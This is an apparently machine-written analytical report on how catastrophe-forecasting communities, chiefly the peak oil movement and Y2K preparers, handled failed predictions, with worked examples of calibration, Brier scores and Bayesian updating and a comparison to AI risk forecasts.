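# How catastrophe-forecasting communities handle failed predictions, and what AI risk forecasters can learn from them

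## What is a catastrophe-forecasting community, and when has a prediction failed?

In *The End of Cheap Oil*, Campbell and Laherrère (1998), two veterans of the oil industry, forecast that world oil production would start to decline before 2010 and that prices could rise radically as a result. The decline did not come, and in 2025 the world produced 100.6 million barrels a day, nearly 9 million more than ten years earlier, according to the Energy Institute's 2026 *Statistical Review of World Energy*.

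Meanwhile, the forecast had gained a following under the name "peak oil". In *National Decline as the End of the World*, Schneider-Mayerson (2013) estimates that over 200,000 Americans adopted an apocalyptic version of it between 2005 and 2010. They were part of a catastrophe-forecasting community, which consists of people who share a forecast of large-scale harm and the institutions they build around it, such as journals, forums, conferences and campaigns. In *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed*, Greer (2016), a member of the movement, recalls conferences in Washington attended by members of Congress, a lobbying office with a paid director, and two influential websites, The Oil Drum and Energy Bulletin. Forecasters of famine and resource exhaustion have also formed such communities, as have religious groups that expected the world to end on a particular day.

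People in such a community play different roles. Modellers make the forecasts, as Campbell and Laherrère did using records of some 18,000 oil fields. Popularisers explain them to a general audience, as James Howard Kunstler did in his bestseller *The Long Emergency* (2005). Kaminski (2017), reviewing the book *Peak Oil*, calls Kunstler's book the bible of the subject for many readers, himself included. Campaigners press institutions to act, and in 2005 a Republican and a Democrat in the US House of Representatives founded a Congressional Peak Oil Caucus. Many other members prepare for the catastrophe. When Schneider-Mayerson surveyed adherents, nearly 75% had stockpiled goods, one in five had changed occupation and only 11% had done nothing. He found his respondents through two peak oil blogs, one of them Kunstler's, so the percentages probably overstate how much the wider following prepared.

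These jobs are worth distinguishing because the people who do them rarely predict quite the same thing. Campbell and Laherrère wrote that with enough preparation the move away from oil "need not be traumatic", whereas the adherents in the survey expected the imminent collapse of industrial society. Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, saw the same split from inside the movement, where sober analysis sat next to predictions that billions would die. Ben Landau-Taylor (2026), in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, argues that popularisers usually drop the theorists' qualifications, partly because they do not follow the argument and partly because they want a more sensational story. He also blames the theorists, who he says are generally happy to lend their authority to the popular version.

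### The parts of a prediction

A prediction has missed if its stated date or condition has passed without the stated outcome, whatever the reason. It has still missed if people acted on the warning and prevented the harm, even though the forecaster may deserve credit for the averted catastrophe.

It can be hard to settle whether a predicted outcome occurred. Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 forecast concerned conventional oil, roughly the oil that flows from ordinary wells. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA) concluded that conventional crude output had probably peaked in 2006, at 70 million barrels a day (National Geographic, 2010). The IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025) reports that conventional crude output was about 63 million barrels a day in 2024, and that growth in total output had come from shale oil, oil sands and liquids from gas fields. It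 also notes that there is no single definition of conventional oil. Campbell and Laherrère were therefore wrong about total output, which is what matters to fuel buyers, but arguably right about conventional oil if it is defined narrowly.

Most forecasts of catastrophe include claims about when the harm will come, what will cause it, how bad it will be, and what society will do about it. Any of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right.

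The date is the easiest part of a prediction to check. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and it did not. A forecaster whose date has passed can still say the event is late, and nobody can show otherwise until it happens or becomes impossible.

Landau-Taylor cites nuclear winter as an example of a doubtful mechanism. In the 1980s, scientists argued that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Smoke from the oil-well fires of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere, but it cleared sooner than the models implied. This evidence weakens the case for the mechanism but does not refute it, because neither case involved a burning city. No nuclear war has tested the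 whole forecast.

Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, overestimated how much harm the next war would do. He told Parliament in 1932 that it would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. The war came, and it included the bombing of cities, but European civilisation survived. The war killed roughly 7% of Europe's population, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, which is about the share that died in the Thirty Years' War.

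Forecasters often leave their assumptions about society's response unstated. Members of the peak oil movement assumed that events would soon force governments to listen. Greer thinks this assumption hurt them more than their failed predictions did, because they had no plan for being ignored. Campbell and Laherrère underestimated the oil industry, doubting that companies could find the time and money to expand unconventional sources fast enough. According to the IEA, output of tight oil, which drillers extract by fracturing shale and similar rock, doubled from about 5 to 10 million barrels a day between 2015 and 2024 alone.

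### What counts against a forecast

Forecasts also differ in form, which determines what evidence can count against them. A point forecast names an outcome and a date. In 1956, M. King Hubbert, the Shell geologist whose method Campbell and Laherrère refined, projected that oil output in the lower 48 American states would peak in 1969, give or take a year. Campbell and Laherrère report that it peaked in 1970. If output had kept rising through the 1970s, that alone would have proved him wrong.

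A probability forecast is harder to prove wrong, because no single outcome refutes it unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, publishes such forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If no such AI exists when 2028 begins, that will be some evidence against their forecast and much stronger evidence against a forecast of 95%. Readers can judge whether a forecaster's percentages are reliable only by checking many of them against outcomes.

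A conditional forecast fails only if its condition holds and the predicted outcome does not follow. The same group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Such an AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If governments impose a long pause, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. A forecaster can therefore make a forecast much less likely to fail by attaching a condition that is vague or likely to be broken. Campbell and Laherrère expected oil production to peak in the first decade of the century "barring a global recession", and a global recession began in 2008.

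A scenario describes in detail one way that events could go, without claiming that they will go that way. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is the best-known example in AI. Many readers took the title for a prediction, so the authors had to add a note explaining that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2032. A forecaster's median is later than the mode in this way when the forecaster thinks a long delay is quite possible.

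Landau-Taylor complains, with some justification, that people who speak only of scenarios never have to be publicly wrong, since no particular date can prove a scenario false. But a detailed scenario specifies the order and pace of events, which anyone can compare with what happens. Lifland and colleagues did this for their own scenario in November 2026. Using estimates by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, they concluded that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as their scenario had predicted for five months later.

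### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Petroleum engineers routinely apply the idea to oil reserves. A field's "P90" estimate is the amount they think it is 90% likely to yield at least, so about nine fields in ten should produce their P90 figure or more. Campbell and Laherrère complained, among other things, that companies and governments published whichever figure suited them in official oil statistics, from the conservative P90 to the optimistic P10, and were vague about which one they had used.

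The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, condenses a record into one number. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. The score is the average of these squares over all *N* forecasts, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Suppose three forecasters assess the same twenty warnings, of which six come true.

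| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 90% for all twenty | No | 0.57 |
| Cautious | 30% for all twenty | Yes | 0.21 |
| Discerning | 50% for ten (five happen), 10% for ten (one happens) | Yes | 0.17 |

The cautious forecaster scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each of the six events that happened and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on each of the fourteen that did not, which averages 0.21. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. The alarmist scores far worse than that, despite having predicted all six disasters. Calibration is also only part of accuracy. The discerning forecaster scores better than the cautious one by distinguishing the likelier disasters from the rest.

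We can learn almost nothing from scoring a single forecast. If a community's one large prediction has not yet come due, outsiders can score its members only on smaller predictions that come due earlier.

### After the miss

When a prediction fails, the people who made it can revise it, redefine it, explain away the failure or abandon it. Members of the same community often respond differently at the same time.

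Forecasters revise a prediction when they change its date, its probability or the model behind it, and say so. They can do this before the deadline. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028, citing reasons that included test results from newer models. In the November update, the group reported that the speed-up implied by METR's estimates had less than a 4% chance under its own model, and considered where the model might have gone wrong.

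To redefine a forecast is to keep its wording but change what the words refer to. A writer who predicted that oil output in general would fall, but now speaks only of conventional crude, has redefined the forecast. Campbell and Laherrère did not redefine theirs, because they wrote "conventional" from the start.

Someone who explains away a miss keeps the forecast and its meaning but argues that the miss should not count, for example because a recession postponed peak oil or because the warning worked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an argument that protects a forecaster's theory in this way a belief-system defence. Such an argument may still be true, since recessions do cut demand for oil and some warnings do work.

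Communities seldom announce that they have abandoned a prediction. The Oil Drum closed and left its old pages online, and Energy Bulletin changed its name and its subject. Landau-Taylor thinks people wait twenty or thirty years for a predicted apocalypse and then drift away. The American peak oil movement ended sooner, if Schneider-Mayerson is right that it lasted from 2004 to 2011.

Making a wrong prediction is different from handling the error badly, and sometimes it isn't a fault at all. The physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" a few years before he and his colleagues produced one. The essay *Failures in technology forecasting* points out that if Fermi meant a 10% chance, he may have been well calibrated, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu found that the futurists who predicted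 poorly also handled their errors badly. They made no serious attempt to evaluate them, and promoted new predictions by citing a few old ones that had come true or sounded as if they had. The more accurate futurists tended to have a record of learning from their errors. Luu's comparison can't show whether this learning made them more accurate, because people who understand a subject well may also find its lessons easier to learn. Still, forecasters who never examine their errors can't find out what caused them and are likely to repeat them.

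### The AI risk community

The people who forecast catastrophe from AI form a community of the same kind. They believe that AI systems may soon exceed human abilities and that, if nobody has learned to control them, the outcome could be human extinction or something close to it. The AI Futures Project builds models, and a group called Stop AI campaigns in the street. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on such risks, described by Hadshar, with 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) and 89 experts. Some members think the danger is both likely and near. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will have ended normal life for his readers, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the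 chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Critics compare these forecasts with earlier alarms that came to nothing. *Lessons From Peak Oil* (2025) uses the oil forecasters' failure as a case against AI doom, and Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares the AI forecasts to *The Population Bomb* because both extend an exponential curve until it ends in disaster. The communities clearly resemble each other socially, with technical experts at the centre and a vivid story around them, but faster technical progress affects their forecasts differently. Oil forecasters went wrong partly because they underestimated how much drilling would improve, which delayed the shortage, whereas AI that improves faster than expected brings the forecast danger closer.

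## How much should a missed catastrophe change anyone's mind?

When a forecast catastrophe fails to arrive, the quiet period is evidence against the forecast. The less likely that quiet would have been if the forecaster were right, the more it counts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is a way to calculate how much.

Suppose two forecasters disagree about some catastrophe. The alarmed one puts its hazard rate at 10%, which means that in any year when it has not yet happened, it has a 10% chance of happening. The calm one puts the rate at 1%. An onlooker has no idea who is right and gives each view 50%. Five quiet years then pass. If the alarmed forecaster is right, the chance of that was 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the calm one is right, it was 0.99⁵, or 0.95. The onlooker's new probability for the alarmed view is

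(0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.38

Belief in the 10% rate has fallen only from 50% to about 38%, because even the alarmed forecaster thought five quiet years more likely than not. It would fall to 28% after ten quiet years and 13% after twenty.

Forecasters who set a deadline put more of their credibility at risk. The table shows how five years without a catastrophe change the probability that each of several high-risk forecasts is right, starting at 50% against the same low-risk forecast.

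| Alarmed forecast | Chance of five quiet years if it is right | Belief in it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.59 | 38% |
| 50% within five years | 0.50 | 34% |
| 90% within five years | 0.10 | 10% |
| 99% within five years | 0.01 | 1% |

The forecaster who said 10% a year would need about 24 quiet years to lose as much credibility as the one who said "90% within five years" loses in five. Someone who says only that the catastrophe will come one day gives no probability for any particular period, so no quiet period can count against the warning. Such a warning is also of little use to anyone deciding when to prepare.

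All this assumes that the danger is the same every year. Some forecasters expect almost no risk until a technology reaches a certain level of capability, and a great deal afterwards. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe have this form, because they concern systems more capable than people. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence against these forecasts, but their main claim also can't be tested until AI reaches that level.

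### Late, or never?

A forecaster who names a date usually makes two claims, that the event will happen and that it will happen by then. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 40% chance of coming in the next five years, which makes a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those years pass without one, the chance that it will ever happen drops only from 50% to 37.5%. A believer who says "I was wrong about the date, not about the event" may therefore be reasoning properly, provided that he also becomes less sure of the event.

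Repeated postponements should steadily lower belief in a forecaster's theory. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within five years and, each time the deadline passes, says the same about the next five. Against the calm rival, belief in the forecaster's theory falls from 50% to 34% after one miss, then to 22%, 13% and 7%. No single miss is decisive, and each may have a sensible excuse, but after four the theory has little support left. Some peak oil forecasters moved their dates back several times, and their theory should have lost support in the same way.

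After a missed prediction, a forecaster can lose less credibility by changing the theory as well as the date, for instance to fix a specific error in a model. The repaired theory hasn't failed yet, but it should start with less credibility than the original did, because a failed theory can be repaired in many ways and most of them will be wrong.

### Y2K

The calculations so far leave out the possibility that people act on the warning. The sociologist Robert K. Merton pointed out in 1936 that a public prediction can change the events it describes. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Marx's followers helped spread trade unions, which slowed the predicted decline. A forecaster who makes a self-defeating prediction like this ends up with the same record as one who was simply wrong.

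The Y2K computer bug is the most expensive modern example of a missed catastrophe, if it counts as one. To save storage, early programmers wrote years with two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that banks, power stations, lifts and aircraft would all fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a Commerce Department estimate that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem. Global estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, but Martyn Thomas warns in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that they are "not well evidenced".

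Very little broke at midnight. Thomas lists some exceptions, including reported shutdowns at 15 nuclear reactors and a video shop that charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched Y2K repair. In the worst case he gives, which came to light later, a computer system used in nine British hospitals got women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results.

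Useful evidence on whether the Y2K repairs prevented something much worse has to come from tests that engineers ran beforehand and from places that did little to prepare. A quiet night in a country that had fixed its computers can't settle it, because we would expect one whether the work was vital or pointless.

Tests suggest the Y2K faults were real. In 1998 a Swedish utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant and found that the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. BP told its consultants that one error they had found on its oil platforms justified the whole programme.

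The experience of places that did little to prepare suggests that most Y2K faults didn't matter much. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points to Italy, where the official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and to eastern Europe, which almost entirely ignored the problem. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year, but Italy was fine, as were the many small firms and schools that had done nothing. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted and that, outside a few critical systems, organisations could have fixed things after they broke.

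Defenders of the work have several replies. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, reported that the price of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents, as automated tools improved and early starters shared what they had learned. Countries that began late could therefore do the same work quickly and cheaply. The Senate committee added that many of them turned their clocks back or ran equipment by hand, and that governments under-reported their failures. On the Center's website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, told Barton of the New Zealand Herald that countries such as Russia and Bulgaria depended much less on technology.

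Quiggin answered some of these objections. He argued that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that countries running old software should have suffered most. If the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that somebody had to check one by one, a country that started late could not have escaped it by borrowing other people's results. And if borrowing did work, Australia could have done it too.

Italy is a weaker example than he suggests, though. In figures that Thomas reproduces, Italy spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, half the $195 spent in the United States. Bulgaria, at $2 by the same measure, is closer to a country that did nothing, but Logan's objection applies more strongly to it.

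I don't think either side is completely right, but the evidence on embedded chips distinguishes between two versions of the forecast.

The apocalyptic forecast depended on those chips, which were embedded in lifts, pumps and power stations and would have turned a billing problem into a collapse if they had failed. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, testing had lowered that estimate to 0.001%. The apocalyptic forecast was therefore wrong whether or not anyone made repairs. The milder forecast, that business and medical systems would cause costly trouble if left unrepaired, was probably right.

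We still don't know how much of the money was well spent. The market research firm IDC blamed hype for $70 billion of the cost, roughly a fifth of its estimate of the worldwide total. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the event, Quiggin complains that almost no peer-reviewed research weighed the costs against the benefits, and that hardly anyone has changed their mind. Most of the people who judged the spending had already taken a side. Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K services, the Senate committee was assessing a campaign it had promoted, and Quiggin had been a public sceptic since 1999.

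### When nobody survives to keep score

Unlike Y2K, human extinction would leave no one to check the forecasts afterwards. Every extinction forecast that anyone can check has therefore failed, and would have however good the forecasters were. For the same reason, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0% every year will have a perfect Brier score for as long as anyone is alive to calculate it.

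*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the same effect distorts estimates of natural risks. Its example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption and 5 have one that humanity survives. Only 5 of the 55 worlds with survivors, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, so survivors who relied on their own history would put the risk at 9% when it was 50%. *Anthropic Shadow* also argues that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that nobody could survive.

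Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that there is any such bias. If the catastrophe in the hazard-rate example would kill everyone, any survivor will look back on five quiet years, whichever forecaster is right. If survivors take their own survival for granted, they learn nothing from the quiet years, and their belief in the 10% rate stays at 50%. If they count their survival as evidence, it falls to 38%, as before. Counting it seems right, because people are less likely to survive five years in the more dangerous world. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a related point about a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Once the inhabitants have their historical record, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour.

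Whoever is right about extinction, the problem hardly affects forecasts of famine or oil shortage, because people survive those events and can observe them. Even for extinction, forecasters can use other evidence.

Smaller disasters are one source of evidence about larger ones. Small asteroid impacts leave craters as well as survivors who can study them. Ćirković and colleagues suggest extrapolating from these impacts to large ones, then comparing the result with craters elsewhere in the solar system, where the record doesn't depend on observers having survived.

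We can learn even more from near misses, because they ought to be more common than disasters. Suppose both forecasters in the hazard-rate example agree that there are about ten close calls for every catastrophe. A 10% hazard rate then implies roughly one close call a year, and a 1% rate implies one a decade. Five years with neither a catastrophe nor a close call would cut belief in the 10% rate from 50% to under 1%. Five years with no catastrophe but three close calls would instead raise it from 50% to about 87%. But it is hard to decide what counts as a close call. For example, the Swedish reactor's computers could not handle the year 2000, but they failed by shutting the reactor down, which is what a safety engineer would want.

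Forecasters can also make intermediate predictions, which can be checked before the main one. The consulting firm Gartner estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999. Quiggin reasoned that 2000 should therefore have about twice as many failures as 1999. He knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. In surveys before the new year, however, over 70% of companies said they had already had minor faults, and more followed, as expected.

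### Do past false alarms make the next one false?

A common argument against worrying about AI is that people have wrongly predicted doom before. In his 2024 essay "Coffeepocalypse", the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a version of this argument based on rulers' past fears that coffee would lead to sedition. He objected that one groundless fear shows only that groundless fears exist, which everybody already knew. People have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol, which both did enormous harm. He added that when someone goes looking for a failed alarm, finding one should hardly change a listener's mind, since the search was bound to succeed. He acknowledged that his own side does the same thing when it cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy shortly before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

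A better form of the argument uses every forecast of civilisation-wide catastrophe that gathered a community and named a date, rather than picked examples. These forecasts form a reference class, a set of similar cases, and the number that came true gives a starting estimate for a new one. If there were twenty such forecasts and none came true, a standard rule of thumb from Laplace, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would give the next forecast a chance of 1 in 22, or about 5%. Evidence about the particular danger could then raise or lower that estimate.

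Alexander doubts that anyone could do the counting, and the cases in this report partly support him. Stanley Baldwin was wrong that the next war would end European civilisation but right that a terrible war was coming. Quiggin counts Y2K as a false alarm, while Martyn Thomas counts it as a success. If a forecast of extinction were correct, nobody would be left to record it. Still, a rough count made without cherry-picking would have some value, and Alexander's objection to single anecdotes is not enough to dismiss it.

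Such a count measures how far to trust alarm. Suppose someone who has never heard of the AI risk community thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If communities like it form around imaginary dangers as readily as around real ones, learning that it exists should leave the estimate at 5%. The estimate should not fall towards zero, because other people's mistakes about oil or food are not evidence about how AI systems behave.

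Past failures are evidence about the danger itself when the new forecasters reason the same way as the old ones. Recht's comparison of AI forecasts with *The Population Bomb* is an argument of this stronger kind because it rests on the exponential curves in both. Judging it requires knowing what slowed the earlier growth and whether anything similar is likely to slow the growth in AI.

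## What did the peak oil forecasters predict, and where did they go wrong?

Peak oil forecasters also extended a curve into the future, but theirs rose, peaked and fell. Hubbert, who drew the most influential one in 1956, started from undisputed facts. A region produces no oil before anyone drills there and none after the last well closes, and its total production can't exceed what the ground holds. To predict when production would peak, he and his successors also had to assume a shape for the curve and a figure for total production. Most of their errors came from those two assumptions.

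### Hubbert's model

Hubbert drew his first curves by hand, as Deming (2023) explains in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. By 1962 he was using the logistic curve, which a Belgian demographer had devised in the nineteenth century to describe populations. In its usual form the model is one equation:

P = kQ(1 − Q/URR)

Q is all the oil a region has produced, and P is its output per year. URR, the ultimately recoverable resource, is all the oil the region will ever produce. The constant k is the rate at which Q grows at the start, when the bracket is close to 1. Jones and Willms (2018), in *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, explain why somebody might believe the equation. A larger Q means a larger oil industry, with more equipment and more customers, which raises output. The bracket is the share of the oil still in the ground, and as it shrinks, the remaining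 oil gets harder to extract.

Suppose a region has a URR of 2,000 billion barrels and k is 6% a year.

| Produced so far, Q (billion barrels) | Output, P (billion barrels a year) | P/Q |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.8 | 5.4% |
| 500 | 22.5 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 3.0% |
| 1,500 | 22.5 | 1.5% |
| 1,800 | 10.8 | 0.6% |

Output peaks when Q is half the URR, at a rate of k × URR/4, and then falls as steeply as it rose. Plotted against time, P is a bell-shaped curve and Q is an S-shaped curve.

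The last column shows how forecasters estimated the URR when they didn't know it. Dividing the equation by Q gives

P/Q = k − (k/URR) × Q

which is a straight line. A forecaster needs only past production figures. He plots P/Q against Q, draws the best line through the points and extends it until it reaches zero. The value of Q there is the URR, and half of it marks the peak. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, used this plot to put the world's peak in 2005. Partly in jest, he named the day as Thanksgiving, 24 November.

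The method can fit the past closely and still be wrong. When Jones and Willms applied it to 52 years of world production up to 2016, they got a URR of 1,740 billion barrels. A second way of fitting the curve gave 1,920 billion and matched the record of cumulative production very well, but it implied that output had peaked in 2001, when the same data showed output still rising fifteen years later. Cumulative production is a smooth, rising series, so many curves can fit it and still give different forecasts.

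### How far the date moves when the total changes

In the mid-2000s the world produced about 27 billion barrels of crude a year, or 74 million a day. If the ultimately recoverable resource (URR) is 500 billion barrels larger than a forecaster thought, the halfway point moves by half of that, 250 billion barrels. At 27 billion a year, the world would reach it a little over nine years later than forecast.

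By the same calculation, an extra billion barrels delays the peak by about a week. Pessimists found this reassuring, because it seemed to mean that their dates would be roughly right even if their estimates of the oil supply were far off. In *The End of Cheap Oil*, Campbell and Laherrère wrote that an error of a few hundred billion barrels would hardly change their date. They pointed to a rival who thought 55% more oil remained than they did but still expected the peak within 15 years.

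But estimates of the total differed by much more than a few hundred billion barrels. Campbell and Laherrère estimated that the world had used 800 billion barrels of conventional oil and had about 1,000 billion left. That put the halfway point at 900 billion, only four years away at the 1998 rate of production. With a URR of 3,000 billion, the halfway point would be 1,500 billion, and the world would reach it in the 2020s. The UK Energy Research Centre, which is publicly funded, reviewed more than 500 studies of oil depletion and found that estimates at the time ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels. The review's main report, *Global Oil Depletion* (Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, 2009), concluded that a wide range of assumptions about the total and the shape of the curve gave peak dates between 2009 and 2031.

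Actual oil production need not peak at the halfway point either. Sorrell and colleagues found that most regions had peaked well before producing half their recoverable oil.

### The dates

Hubbert owes his reputation to his forecast of when American oil production would peak, but Deming shows that he gave two dates. He put the peak in 1965 based on his own estimate of 150 billion barrels of American oil. He got the famous date of 1970 by raising the total to 200 billion barrels, which he seems to have regarded as the most that was possible.

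Campbell's forecasts moved more often. *Dire Prophecy*, a 2004 newspaper profile reposted by Resilience, traces them to a study he did for the Norwegian government in 1989. In a book two years later, he concluded that world output would peak around 1995. In the mid-1990s, he and a colleague switched from public figures to a private database of individual oil fields and moved the date to about 2005. Bentley, Miller and colleagues (2009) list many more such forecasts in *UKERC Review of Evidence for Global Oil Depletion*, including a 2003 Campbell model that put the peak of oil and gas combined at about 2015.

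| Forecast | Oil covered | Predicted peak | What output did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | US crude | 1965, or 1970 with more oil | Peaked in 1970, fell until 2008, passed the 1970 level in 2018 |
| Hubbert, 1956 | World conventional | About 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year | Passed that rate in 1966; all liquids reached about 39 billion in 2025 |
| Hubbert, 1969 | World conventional | 1990 or 2000, depending on URR | Crude was higher in 2005 than on either date |
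| Campbell, 1991 | World oil | About 1995 | Crude rose from about 65 million barrels a day in 1998 to 74 million in 2005 |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1995 | World conventional, without gas liquids | About 2005 | Conventional crude probably peaked in 2006 at 70 million barrels a day; about 63 million in 2024 |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | World conventional | Decline before 2010 | As above |
| Deffeyes, 2005 | World oil | 24 November 2005 | Crude passed its 2005 average in 2008; all liquids rose from 85 million barrels a day in 2005 to about 106 million in 2025 |

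"All liquids" includes crude, liquids from gas fields, biofuels and the extra volume that refineries create in processing. The latest figures come from the IEA's November 2026 forecast, as reported in Chinese by 崔 (2026) in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*. The agency expects supply to fall by 4.8 million barrels a day in 2026 and then rise by 6.6 million to 108.1 million in 2027, which implies about 106 million in 2025 and 101.5 million in 2026. The Energy Institute's lower figure for 2025, 100.6 million, leaves out biofuels and refinery gains. The 2026 drop came from the war with Iran rather than the long-awaited peak, and supply was back to 105.4 million barrels a day by October, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

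Every one of these world forecasts was wrong about all-liquids production. Only the forecasts from the mid to late 1990s for narrowly defined conventional crude hold up better.

### The total kept growing

In practice, the URR is the amount of oil that people will eventually find worth extracting, but forecasters treated it as a fixed quantity that they were gradually measuring. Estimates of it rose steadily. Michael Lynch, a consultant whose clients included the US Department of Energy and Saudi Arabia's national oil company, became the forecasters' most persistent critic. In a 2003 Oil & Gas Journal article, *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*, he noted that Campbell's estimate of the world total rose from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. In 30 of 57 countries, companies had already discovered more oil than Campbell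 and Laherrère estimated in 1997 that those countries would ever yield.

Much of the increase came from fields companies already knew about. When the developers of the Hibernia field, off Newfoundland, applied for approval, they expected it to yield 563 million barrels over about 20 years. Jones and Willms report that it produced its billionth barrel in December 2016 and its operators then expected 1.6 billion by about 2040, partly because they had learned to drill farther sideways.

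Campbell and Laherrère knew that reserve figures grew, and had a serious argument for ignoring the growth. They said that estimates for old fields rise because engineers were too cautious at the start, so the extra barrels belong to the year the field was discovered. With the revisions backdated this way, discoveries peaked in the early 1960s and then declined. In the 1990s companies were finding about 7 billion barrels a year, while the world used more than three times as much.

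Backdating is a sensible way to study discovery, but it doesn't show that the estimates have stopped growing. Sorrell and colleagues found that growth in existing fields had added more to world reserves over the previous decade than new discoveries had, and that cautious reporting was not the main cause. The US Geological Survey had forecast this growth for 1995 to 2025, and peak oil writers had attacked the forecast as fanciful. Bentley and colleagues, who had some sympathy with the critics, reported that 28% of the forecast growth had occurred in the first 27% of the period. Lynch pointed out in the Oil & Gas Journal that even the company that owned Campbell and Laherrère's database estimated that the world had twice as much recoverable oil left as they did.

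### Shale and the price of oil

Hubbert's equation doesn't allow for new technology to start a second rise in production, though one of his own examples had one. Illinois production peaked early, then peaked again about four times as high after prospectors began using seismographs there in 1937. Ohio, which Hubbert used to illustrate a single peak, had its highest output in the 1890s until it beat that record in 2019, according to Deming. Hubbert said several times that a production curve could have more than one peak, but he forecast American output with only one.

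Hydraulic fracturing of shale revived oil production across the country, as the seismograph had in Illinois. American output had fallen to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, half its 1970 level. It reached 4.5 billion in 2019, more than six times what the higher of Hubbert's curves predicted for that year. Deming also blames Hubbert's politics for the error, since in the 1930s Hubbert belonged to a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy. That may explain why the conclusion appealed to him, but the forecast was wrong regardless of his politics.

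In *The End of Cheap Oil*, Campbell and Laherrère expected the world to produce 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over 60 years, an average of about 32 million barrels a day. They called this estimate sceptical, but it was generous. They misjudged how soon the industry would find the money to produce that oil.

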